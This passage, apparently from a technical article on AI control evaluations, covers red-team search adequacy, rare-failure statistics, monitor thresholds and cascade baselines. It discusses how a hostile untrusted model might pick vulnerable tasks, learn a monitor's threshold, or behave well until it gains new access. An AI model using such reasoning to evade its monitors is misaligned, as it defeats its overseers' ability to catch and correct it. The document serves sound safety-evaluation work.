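|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP (disguises the model's confidence) | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% | 14× |
| RelaxLoss (stops training from fitting too closely) | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% | 34× |
| SELENA (learns from models that had not seen each image) | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% | 8× |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR version (learns mostly without labels) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% | 7× |
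| Self-supervised, MoCo version | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% | 33× |
| DFKD (learns from synthetic images) | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% | 56× |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4× |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 4× |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% | 7× |

Earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by about an order of magnitude, and the stronger test also changed the ranking of the five defences. DFKD had the lowest leakage on the standard test but the second-highest on the stronger one. On the standard test, DFKD also had better accuracy and less leakage than high-accuracy DP-SGD, which put the latter off the frontier. On the stronger test, high-accuracy DP-SGD is on the frontier and DFKD is off it, because SELENA has better accuracy and less leakage than DFKD.

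The tuned baseline, DP-SGD, leaked about a tenth as much at its medium-accuracy setting as HAMP, the most private of the five defences, and was slightly more accurate. Every defence about as accurate as the high-accuracy version of DP-SGD leaked at least 5.5 times as much. But when the researchers raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, its leakage rose to 63.2%, making it both less accurate and less private than SELENA.

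Better attacks explain none of the increase for RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, because the researchers used the standard attack in both columns and changed only the images on which they measured leakage. Against HAMP, however, adapting the attack nearly tripled the leakage even on ordinary images. The tenfold figure therefore reflects both better attacks and a stricter definition of harm. It also comes from a single dataset, and Aerni and colleagues do not claim that their attacks or test images were the best possible. They tried and failed to improve on the standard attack against DFKD, so the 72.2% figure for that defense may be too low.

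### What has followed

Later privacy research has addressed the criticisms unevenly. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) supports the first by finding that unusual records are especially exposed even in models that do not overfit. Modi and colleagues tested their filter with attacks tailored to it and compared the filter with ordinary DP-SGD. But *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that tests of privacy guarantees often still rely on weak attacks.

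*DIME* (2026) shows why averages remain a problem. It tested five attacks on an image generator trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 and 10. All five did about as well as guessing, and the paper calls DP-SGD an "effective, complete defense". That claim is well supported at ε = 1, where the privacy guarantee limits any attacker to identifying a given image about 2.7% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate. The limit rises to 55% at ε = 4, and there is no limit at ε = 10. For those two versions, the claim of a complete defense rests on five attacks and an average over the whole population. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) is more careful about a similar result. Four attacks did little better than chance even at ε = 8, but the paper warns that stronger attacks, or attacks with access to the model's internals, might do better.

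### From privacy to control

The main lesson carries over to control because both fields plot a trade-off where a design's position on one axis depends on a search over attacks. A search that suits one design better than another can reverse their ranking, as it did with DFKD and DP-SGD. The people who design a safeguard also have a reason to stop looking for attacks once it seems to work.

The size of the effect does not carry over to control evaluations. A failure rate of 0.30 can't rise tenfold, and much of the increase came from measuring the most exposed images instead of the average one. The nearest equivalent in control is a hostile model that can choose which tasks to attack. How much this choice matters depends on whether the evaluators count failures per task or over a longer period.

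Two other differences affect the safety estimate in opposite ways. The privacy attacker answers one yes-or-no question, and researchers have spent years improving the standard method for answering it. An untrusted model doing open-ended work has far more possible actions, so a control red team may miss more attacks and overstate safety. But the privacy attacker could practise on dozens of similar classifiers. A deployed model may get no practice, in which case a red team that rehearsed hundreds of times would overstate the danger.

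### Showing that a search was adequate

Evaluators can't prove that no stronger attack exists, but they can help readers judge how likely one is. At a minimum, they should state how many people took part in the search and for how long, how many attacks they tried, how many runs they used, and why they stopped. Stopping because the budget ran out is less reassuring than stopping because new attempts no longer improved on earlier ones.

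Readers can check the second claim against a plot of failure rate by effort. Suppose the best attack so far succeeds on 12% of tasks after 10 hours, 21% after 20, 27% after 40 and 28% after 80. The curve is flattening, so another 80 hours of the same work would probably add little. If it were still climbing steeply at 80 hours, the reported safety would mostly reflect the limit on hours spent looking for attacks.

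The points on this curve need to come from tasks that the red team never sees. On the tasks used to select the attack, the winner's curse makes the curve rise even if the attacks don't improve. In the earlier table, the best measured rate rises from 13.5% with 5 attacks to 17.5% with 100, although all the attacks are equally good. The evaluators can score the current best attack at each stage on the same hidden set of tasks, as long as they don't tell the red team the results.

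A flat curve is evidence only about the kinds of attack the team tried. The standard attack on HAMP identified 2.1% of images, and more effort on the same approach might well have left that figure unchanged, but a different approach nearly tripled it. This is the best argument for a second, independent team. If one team's best attack succeeds on 28% of tasks and the other's on 45%, the reported safety should be 0.55, and readers learn that the first team's flat curve was misleading. Teams that start from the same list of ideas are hardly independent, even if they have different employers.

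With two teams, evaluators can also roughly estimate how many weaknesses both teams missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 distinct weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's list, so its 10 are perhaps half of all the weaknesses, for a total of 20. The teams found 16 between them, leaving about 4. The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missed weaknesses too low.

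The evaluation also needs to be tested. The name-and-shame defence was useful because everyone could agree that it should fail, yet it passed the usual evaluation. Control evaluators can include a deliberately weakened setting and check whether the red team finds the fault without being told about it. If the team misses it, they have probably missed other weaknesses too.

A safety estimate depends as much on what the red team knew as on how hard it worked. In the privacy study, the adapted attack on the MoCo classifier identified 3.6% of ordinary training images when the attacker saw only the finished classifier's answers, and 23.6% when the attacker had access to its internal workings. A safety figure reported without the attacker's level of access could reflect either condition. Evaluators should say whether the red team knew the protocol, the exact values of the setting and the kind of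 tasks involved, and whether it saw the results of earlier attempts. They should also say whether it ran a new search for each setting. An attack chosen against a lenient setting may do poorly against a strict one that has a different weakness, making the strict one look too safe. Random switching between settings also needs its own search, because the best attack on the mixture may not be the best attack on any single setting.

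### Whether the worst case is too harsh

The case for scoring by the strongest attack is that a hostile model would choose its attack, and nobody knows how likely it is to choose each one. An average over attacks needs those probabilities, and adding useless attacks also lowers it. If one attack succeeds on 40% of tasks and 19 others never succeed, the average success rate is only 2%. Aerni and colleagues make the same criticism of privacy scores, which improve when someone adds safe records to the dataset, even though the exposed records are no safer.

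One objection to using the strongest attack is that the red team may be more capable than the model it stands in for. It may know the exact threshold, practise as often as it likes and include experts who have studied the protocol for months. If the real model has none of these advantages, the operator gives up useful work to guard against an attack the model could not carry out. Modi and colleagues raise a similar point about some privacy tests that let the attacker control the internal calculations of training. They say this assumption is often unrealistic, and note that whoever trains the model can rule it out by doing those calculations in-house and keeping intermediate versions private.

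Their answer suggests that evaluators can meet the objection by leaving out attacks that the deployment prevents and scoring by the strongest of the rest. Aerni and colleagues did something like this with SELENA. The attacker identified 99.7% of the planted images when each had a copy that was always in the training data. They considered that setup not entirely realistic and used the 52.7% from a milder one in their main results.

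It is harder to justify leaving out an attack because the model seems unlikely to think of it. The operator wants to use the untrusted model for its strong capabilities, the evaluators may misjudge its abilities, and its successor will probably be better. It is equally hard to justify assuming that the model doesn't know the threshold if the threshold appears in documents the model can read.

When evaluators can't agree on whether the model would know something, such as the threshold, they can test a red team with that knowledge and one without it. If safety is 0.70 against a red team that knows the threshold and 0.82 against one that doesn't, 0.12 of the safety depends on keeping the threshold secret. The 0.70 is an upper bound on safety against an attacker who knows the threshold, but it may be lower than safety against the real model. Giving the red team extra advantages can therefore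 compensate for an incomplete search for attacks, but nobody can measure by how much.

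## Measuring rare failures and choosing the unit of safety

After a red team settles on its best attack, the evaluators must measure how often it succeeds, which is hardest for the safest settings. The precision of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the evaluators see. At B in the first worked example, where the failure rate is 0.30, 300 runs would produce about 90 failures and a standard error of about 9% of the rate. At a failure rate of 0.001, the same 300 runs have a 74% chance of producing no failures, and at 0.0001 the chance is 97%. The evaluators would probably see no failures at either of these two settings, although one fails ten times as often.

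### What 300 clean runs can show

If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%, so the evaluators can claim a safety of at least 0.99 but not of 1.00. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

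The bound applies only to the attack the evaluators ran and the kind of tasks they sampled. It also assumes they notice every failure. If their scorer misses half of the successful attacks, the bound doubles to 2%.

Testing more attacks does not weaken the bound, as long as each attack gets its own 300 runs. Suppose 20 attacks are tested this way and none causes a failure. If the strongest attack had a failure rate above 1%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in its 300 runs, regardless of the results for the other 19. But if a red team splits 300 runs evenly over 20 attacks, each attack gets only 15, and the bound for the strongest is 18%. A report of "300 attacks, no successes" could describe either experiment.

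### From tasks to deployments

An operator who runs 1,000 tasks cares about the chance of completing all of them without a failure. If each task fails independently with probability p, safety over n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% failure rate per task and n = 1,000, that is about 0.00004, so at least one failure is almost certain.

| Failure rate per task | Safety per task | Over 100 tasks | Over 1,000 tasks | Over 10,000 tasks | Clean runs needed to show it |
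|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 300,000 |

On a chart with a safety axis 10 centimetres tall, points with per-task safety of 0.999 and 0.9999 are less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. Over a deployment of 1,000 tasks, their safety is 0.37 and 0.90 respectively. A reader who sees only the per-task chart would naturally choose the more useful of the two, since they look equally safe.

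Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that events too unlikely to observe in testing will happen with some regularity after a public release. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which averages one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several and others none. Multiplying the number of queries, n, by the chance of failure on each, p, closely approximates the chance of at least one failure only when the product is well below 1.

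Changing the unit does not change which settings are on the frontier, provided that failures are independent and every setting handles the same number of tasks, because (1 − p)ⁿ always falls as p rises. It does change the distances between them, and with them the position of any "knee". (For an operator who switches between settings at random, the result also depends on when the draw takes place.)

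Changing the unit also does not reduce the amount of testing needed. To show that a deployment of 1,000 tasks has at most a 1% chance of a failure, evaluators need a per-task bound of 0.001%, which requires 300,000 runs without a failure. Those runs are equivalent to 300 deployments, the same number the rule of three gives when evaluators count deployments directly.

### Failures that cluster, and systems that stop

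Failures are often not independent. Suppose a configuration error switches off a safeguard in 1% of deployments, every attack in those deployments succeeds, and no attack succeeds elsewhere. The failure rate per task is 1%, as in the first row of the table, but the chance of at least one failure in a 1,000-task deployment is also 1%, whereas the formula gives more than 99.99%. In general, if every task has failure rate p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks can be anywhere from p to np (or 1, if np is larger).

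Clustering also makes a test less informative. In this example, a thousand runs inside one deployment would all fail or all pass, so they provide no more information about the configuration error than one run. Evaluators have to set up the system afresh many times, and the n in the rule of three is the number of fresh set-ups.

The formula is also wrong when the operator shuts the system down at the first alarm. Suppose each attempted attack has probability p of succeeding and probability q of setting off an alarm before it does damage, and otherwise has no effect. A model that keeps attacking until it either succeeds or sets off an alarm succeeds with probability p/(p + q). The next two settings are hypothetical.

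| Setting | Attack succeeds | Alarm stops it | Safety per task | Safety over a long deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 20% | 0.990 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.5% | 2% | 0.995 | 0.80 |

E is safer per task, but D is much safer over the deployment because a model attacking under D usually gets caught before it succeeds. If D and E were equally useful, the choice of unit would determine which one dominates the other.

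Evaluators need to apply the same stopping rule to the honest runs, since each point's safety and usefulness have to be measured under the same setting. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per task, an honest model would work for 200 tasks on average before the shutdown, and would finish 1,000 tasks less than 1% of the time. If the operator investigates each alarm and restarts the system, evaluators need to count the lost time against usefulness, and count any further attempts a restart gives a hostile model against safety.

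### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every clean run alike, though some may have come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. They start from the probability r that a given query leads a model to produce a harmful output, which they call its elicitation probability. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small r. The forecast then takes five steps:

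1. Estimate r for each of the m queries in the test.
2. Convert each r to a score, ψ = −log(−log r), which rises with r and spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give each its rank as a fraction of the test, so that the highest of 1,000 scores stands for about 1 query in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
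5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the line passes through ψ = −2.0 at 1 query in 100 and ψ = −1.5 at 1 in 1,000, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. The score rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is −1.0 (6.6%) for 1 query in 10,000 and −0.5 (19%) for 1 in 100,000. Evaluators can therefore forecast a query with a 19% chance of success from a test of 1,000 queries in which none has much more than a 1% chance.

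The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws come from. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that ψ should belong to this type, but the main support is that the forecasts often work.

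They tested it on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances and four models (two versions of Claude and their base models). From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The average absolute log error was 1.7, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from the typical query. The forecast was within an order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

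An error of 1.7 in base-10 logarithms is a factor of 50. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the finding that 72% were within a factor of 10, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average log error by about 0.7. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little compute. A smaller test that sampled whole answers had a log error of 0.17.

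Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that the forecast works only if the tail stays straight as far as the deployment's scale and the test contains the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. If one kind of query is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other kinds and the forecast can be far too low. They forecast how likely responses to real user prompts marked as toxic were to begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. It was too low by a factor of about 60 in one case, which they chose because the error was large.

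The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its failures fit the line, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. This might suit a developer who can still change the model, but it would not help evaluators assess a model as it stands.

### Sampling that favours rare failures

Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by sampling from a distribution where the failure is more common, then weighting each failure to correct for the change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and an altered version gives the same answer with probability 0.2. Each harmful answer from the altered version then counts as 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 of a failure. A thousand samples from it would contain about 200 harmful answers, which add up to 1 failure in 1,000, the correct rate. The standard error would be about 6% of the rate.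 With 1,000 samples from the original model, it would be about 100%, because only about one sample would contain the harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues built their altered versions by adjusting a model's internal activity so that it refused less often. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The comparison is weakest for the rarest outputs, because they left out requests for which the output never appeared in the 10,000 direct samples they used as a reference. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 37% chance of never appearing in that many samples.

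Their direct samples also show how much the unit matters. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, choosing the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but not after about 1,000 samples per request.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event without altering the model. The method generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones. Each answer has a weight that is split among its copies, so an answer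 with weight 0.01 might become ten copies with weight 0.001 each. Copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged, which keeps the final estimate unbiased however badly the groups are chosen.

Bad grouping reduces precision. In a test on toxic stories, Liu and colleagues estimated a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from 1,048,576 direct samples. This estimate is itself fairly uncertain because it is based on only 13 toxic stories. With 14,336 samples, the best grouping they report for that prompt was about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, but random grouping was only 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ across runs, which is larger than the probability itself.

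The weighted method has a practical advantage when evaluators change what counts as a failure. In another test, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the old samples. Importance sampling estimates were up to 58% too low, because the altered model's samples were concentrated on stories that fit the original definition. Most versions of the weighted method were off by no more than about 6%.

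### Scoring an estimate of zero

To choose between such methods, evaluators need to score their errors. The usual scores fail when a method estimates a probability of exactly zero, because log error requires taking the logarithm of the estimate, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and has a parameter, α, that sets how heavily it penalizes underestimating a risk relative to overestimating it. At α = 1.5, the score penalizes tenfold errors about equally in either direction. At α = 2, it penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as much as a tenfold overestimate.

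They compared estimators on three very small language models, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the ranking depended on α. At α = 1.5, their method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, did better than or about as well as its main alternative. At α = 2, the alternative did better because it tends to overestimate. The second ranking seems more relevant for a safety axis, since overestimating the failure rate sacrifices some useful work, while underestimating it hides a danger. But a method that scores better by overestimating will lower the measured safety of every safe setting, perhaps by different amounts, so evaluators should also report the direction of the bias.

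Such small probabilities are hard to check accurately. Parulekar and Liu computed their reference values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ would be expected to occur only about four times in that many samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and "not certified bounds".

### When the attacker picks the moment

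All these methods treat a failure as the result of chance. In a control evaluation, chance might affect which tasks arrive, whether the safeguards catch a given attack, and what the untrusted model does. Rare-event methods suit the first two. If a trusted model checking the work misses a particular attack once in 10,000 times, importance sampling or the weighted method could measure that rate much faster than direct sampling, at least when the evaluators have access to the trusted model's internals.

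They do not suit the third. Suppose sampling shows that the untrusted model attempts an attack on one task in a million. This estimates how often the model attacks, but it does not justify plotting a safety of 0.999999, because the safety axis assumes that the model is attacking. Jones and colleagues note that searching directly for bad behaviour can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice. That is a fair objection when users send ordinary queries, but a hostile model can deliberately produce an output that would almost never come up by chance, so rarity offers little protection against it.

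The model's choice of which task to attack matters as much. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.9% per task. In a deployment of 1,000 tasks, about ten are vulnerable, and a model that can recognise them will wait for one and succeed with probability 0.90 on its first attempt. An alarm that shuts the system down after a failed attempt helps little, because the first attempt usually succeeds.

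An extreme-value forecast can still help here because it estimates the highest success probability of a fixed attack among n tasks, which is what a model would achieve if it could pick out the most vulnerable task. That maximum is closer to the worst case than the average is. The forecast fails if the model adapts its attack to the deployment or waits for something absent from the test, such as a new kind of access. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive adversaries or changes in the kind of query. A model that behaves well until it gets that access would leave no near misses in the test, so even a million clean runs would not show what it does afterwards.

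It is safer to test whole deployments and let the red team decide when and how often to attack. The evaluators apply the real stopping rule and count a deployment as failed if any attack succeeds. By the rule of three, 300 deployments without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate per deployment for that red team's strategy. If 300 is too many to run, the evaluators can run 30 and, if none fail, report a bound of about 10%, which looks less impressive than 0.9999 per task but is much easier to interpret.

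## Tracing a curve by moving a threshold

A protocol with a threshold has a different setting for each value of the threshold. The threshold typically applies to a suspicion score given to each output, and the protocol flags every output that scores above it. Flagging harmful work increases safety, but flagging honest work reduces usefulness, so lowering the threshold trades usefulness for safety.

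### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows both effects of moving a threshold. It comes from signal detection theory and is common in medical diagnosis. The horizontal axis gives the share of honest outputs that the protocol flags, and the vertical axis gives the share of harmful outputs that it flags.

In this invented example, six honest outputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and four harmful ones score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

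| Cut-off | Honest outputs flagged | Harmful outputs flagged | Point on the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 | (0, 0) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 4 | (0, 0.50) |
| 0.55 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 4 | (0.17, 0.75) |
| 0.35 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | (0.33, 1.00) |
| Below 0.1 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | (1, 1) |

Every ROC curve runs from (0, 0), where the protocol flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A score that perfectly separated harmful from harmless outputs would reach (0, 1), and flagging at random gives the diagonal. In the example, there is no reason to set the cut-off below 0.35, because all the harmful outputs already score above that.

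The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. Here the harmful output scores higher in 21 of the 24 harmful–honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

To turn an ROC curve into a safety–usefulness frontier, evaluators still have to measure usefulness and safety at each cut-off. If the honest outputs that score 0.5 and 0.7 are the most valuable work, flagging that third of the outputs could remove much more than a third of the usefulness. Some harmful outputs that are not flagged may also do no damage.

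### One pass through the sorted scores

Nobody has to count the flagged outputs afresh for every cut-off. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, an article from around 2000, give an algorithm that finds every point in a single pass:

1. Sort all the outputs from the highest score to the lowest, and start one count for honest outputs and one for harmful outputs, both at zero.
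2. Take the next output. If its score differs from the previous one, first plot a point, using each count as a share of its total.
3. Add 1 to the count that the output belongs to, and return to step 2.
4. When the list runs out, plot the last point, which is always (1, 1).

The example has nine distinct scores, so the algorithm plots ten points, including (0, 0). Any other cut-off gives the same result as one of these points. For instance, cut-offs of 0.71 and 0.79 flag the same outputs here, though they might not on new data.

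The condition in step 2 handles ties. Suppose the honest output at 0.7 had scored 0.6, the same as one of the harmful outputs. If the algorithm plotted a point after every output and processed the harmful one first, it would plot (0, 0.75), which means catching three quarters of the harmful outputs with no false alarms. No cut-off can do that, because any cut-off that flags one of the tied outputs flags both. Processing the honest one first would plot (0.17, 0.50), which is too pessimistic. Counting tied outputs together gives a straight line from (0, 0.50) to (0.17, 0.75), which halves the area between the curves that the two orderings would produce.

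Ties are common when a language model gives the score, since it may use only whole numbers from 1 to 10. Such a score allows at most eleven threshold settings, including flagging everything and flagging nothing, no matter how many outputs the evaluators collect.

### A new search for attacks at each threshold

The one-pass algorithm treats the harmful outputs as fixed. That is reasonable in medicine, because a tumour does not change its appearance when a hospital changes its cut-off. An untrusted model, however, can choose a different attack. The formula for safety therefore needs a separate maximum at each threshold t:

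s(t) = 1 − max f(a, t), over every attack a

The strongest attack can differ from one threshold to the next. Suppose one attack produces outputs that score like the four harmful ones above, and it succeeds whenever the protocol fails to flag it. Suppose a second attack looks more like ordinary work but succeeds less often when it isn't flagged.

| Cut-off | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Safety, first attack only | Safety, stronger attack |
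|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A red team that searched only at 0.75 would choose the first attack. If the evaluators reused it at the other cut-offs, they would report perfect safety at 0.35, where the second attack succeeds on one task in five. If they used only the second attack, they would overstate safety at 0.75, reporting 0.70 instead of 0.50. Sampling noise aside, a curve drawn with one fixed attack is too high wherever another attack would do better, and it is never too low.

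Privacy researchers use the same idea in a definition. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) defines a "trade-off function" that gives, for each false-alarm rate, the lowest miss rate that any test for one person's record could achieve. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) uses this function to bound the ROC curve of every possible test, and notes that a formula gives the function exactly for many standard privacy methods. Control evaluators have no such formula, so the red team has to repeat the search.

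Evaluators can at least check the results at different thresholds against each other. As long as flagging an output never helps an attack, making the threshold stricter can't raise a given attack's success rate. Suppose the best attack found at 0.55 succeeds 25% of the time and the best found at the stricter threshold of 0.35 succeeds 30% of the time. The second attack would succeed at least 30% of the time at 0.55, so the search at 0.55 missed it. Evaluators can catch such misses by running every attack they find at every threshold. With five thresholds and one attack from each, that takes 25 sets of runs, which is usually little work compared with the searches. The final figures should come from fresh tasks, since taking the highest of several measured rates brings back the winner's curse.

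### Random mixing and the oracle

An operator can trade safety for usefulness by assigning tasks to models at random, so a curve along which safety falls as usefulness rises is not evidence of a good score. Suppose the operator gives each task to the untrusted model with probability r and otherwise to the trusted model. In the first worked example, the untrusted model's attacks succeed on 60% of its tasks, so random assignment has usefulness r and safety 1 − 0.6r.

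At A's usefulness of 0.40, random mixing has a safety of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for A. At B's usefulness of 0.80, random mixing has a safety of 0.52, compared with 0.70 for B. But at C's usefulness of 0.60, random mixing reaches 0.64 and C only 0.65. C's protocol adds almost nothing over random mixing, which is hard to see from C's position alone.

Random mixing is also the usual baseline for a cascade, in which a weak model answers first and passes a task to a strong model when its confidence is below a threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) compares methods by their "deferral curve", which plots the error rate against the share of tasks passed on. If the cascade passes tasks on at random, the curve is a straight line from the weak model's error rate to the strong model's.

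Measuring from this line makes results easier to interpret. The best realistic method that Warren and Dras tested had a much higher average accuracy on yes/no questions than on common-sense questions, but its gain over random passing was smaller on the yes/no questions (0.025 versus 0.054).

The other reference curve comes from Warren and Dras's oracle, which uses each model's actual errors to decide which tasks to send to the strong model first. It starts with the tasks that only the strong model gets right, then sends those where the models do equally well, and finally those that only the weak model gets right. For example, if both models are right on 35 of 100 tasks, only the strong one on another 35, only the weak one on 5, and neither on 25, the weak model scores 40% and the strong one 70%. The oracle's accuracy climbs from 40% to 75% over the first 35 tasks sent, stays there for the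 next 60, and drops to 70% over the last 5. Random mixing reaches only 50.5% after 35 tasks, so at that rate a score could improve on it by at most 24.5 points.

*Gatekeeper* (2025) draws a lower "ideal" curve, for an oracle that knows only where the weak model errs. In this example, the curve would rise in a straight line from 40% to 70% over the weak model's 60 errors. A score that also reflects which errors the strong model can correct could exceed this curve, although *Gatekeeper* describes it as a limit that no actual strategy can exceed, so Warren and Dras's curve is the safer upper limit.

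These oracles concern the quality of honest work. An oracle for safety would flag every harmful output and no honest one, so it would be in the top right corner of the chart for every protocol. Because that position doesn't depend on the models or the tasks, it is a poor standard for comparison.

### When a score beats random mixing

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states that a cascade beats random mixing on average only if its score ranks the weak model's errors better than chance. The result assumes the strong model is equally accurate at every level of the weak model's confidence. The printed integral omits a factor, the share of tasks passed to the strong model, and without it the claim can fail. The derivation below follows *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026), which has the correct form.

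For each task, let x be 1 if the weak model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let y be the same for the strong model. Let q be the share of tasks on which the weak model is less confident, so that q is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At rate r, the cascade passes on the tasks with q < r, while random mixing passes on every task with probability r. Passing a task on changes the number of right answers by y − x, so the cascade's gain over random mixing is

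gain(r) = E[(y − x)(1{q < r} − r)]

Here E is the average over tasks, and 1{q < r} is 1 if q is below r and 0 otherwise. Averaged over all rates from 0 to 1, the last bracket becomes (1 − q) − ½, or ½ − q. Because q itself averages ½, this gives

average gain = cov(x, q) − cov(y, q)

Under the assumption, the strong model's results are unrelated to q and the second covariance is zero. If a is the weak model's accuracy, the first covariance is a(1 − a) times the difference in average q between its right and wrong answers. Let A be the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A right answer outranks half of the right answers and a share A of the wrong ones, so its average q is a/2 + (1 − a)A. A wrong answer's average q is a(1 − A) + (1 − a)/2. The difference is A − ½, and so

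average gain = a(1 − a)(A − ½)

The gain is positive only if the AUROC, A, is above ½. With a weak model at 40% and an A of 0.8, the gain is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2 percentage points. The oracle in the example above averages 13.8 points more than random mixing, so this score would achieve about half of the possible gain.

Chen tested the result by adding noise to the confidence score of a cascade from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.8. As the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.51, the advantage over random mixing shrank from 12.1 points to 1.2. The formula gives an average advantage of 7.5 points at an AUROC of 0.90, so Chen's figures probably describe a well-chosen threshold rather than an average over all thresholds. A score with an AUROC above ½ may not beat random mixing at every threshold, and a score with an AUROC below ½ can still beat it at some threshold.

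The assumption is often false, because tasks that are hard for a weak model tend to be hard for a strong one. Bouchard's full formula subtracts b(1 − b)(B − ½), where b is the strong model's accuracy and B is how well the same score ranks the strong model's errors. If b is 0.7 and B is also 0.8, the 7.2 points shrink to 0.9. In Bouchard's simulations, the score always ranked the first model's errors with an AUROC of 0.90, but the gain on mathematics problems fell from 3.9 points to −1.1 as the score increasingly reflected difficulty that the models shared. Control evaluators who use such a score to divide up the work can't infer its usefulness from how well it predicts the trusted model's errors, so they need to plot the random line as well.

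### Choosing the thresholds

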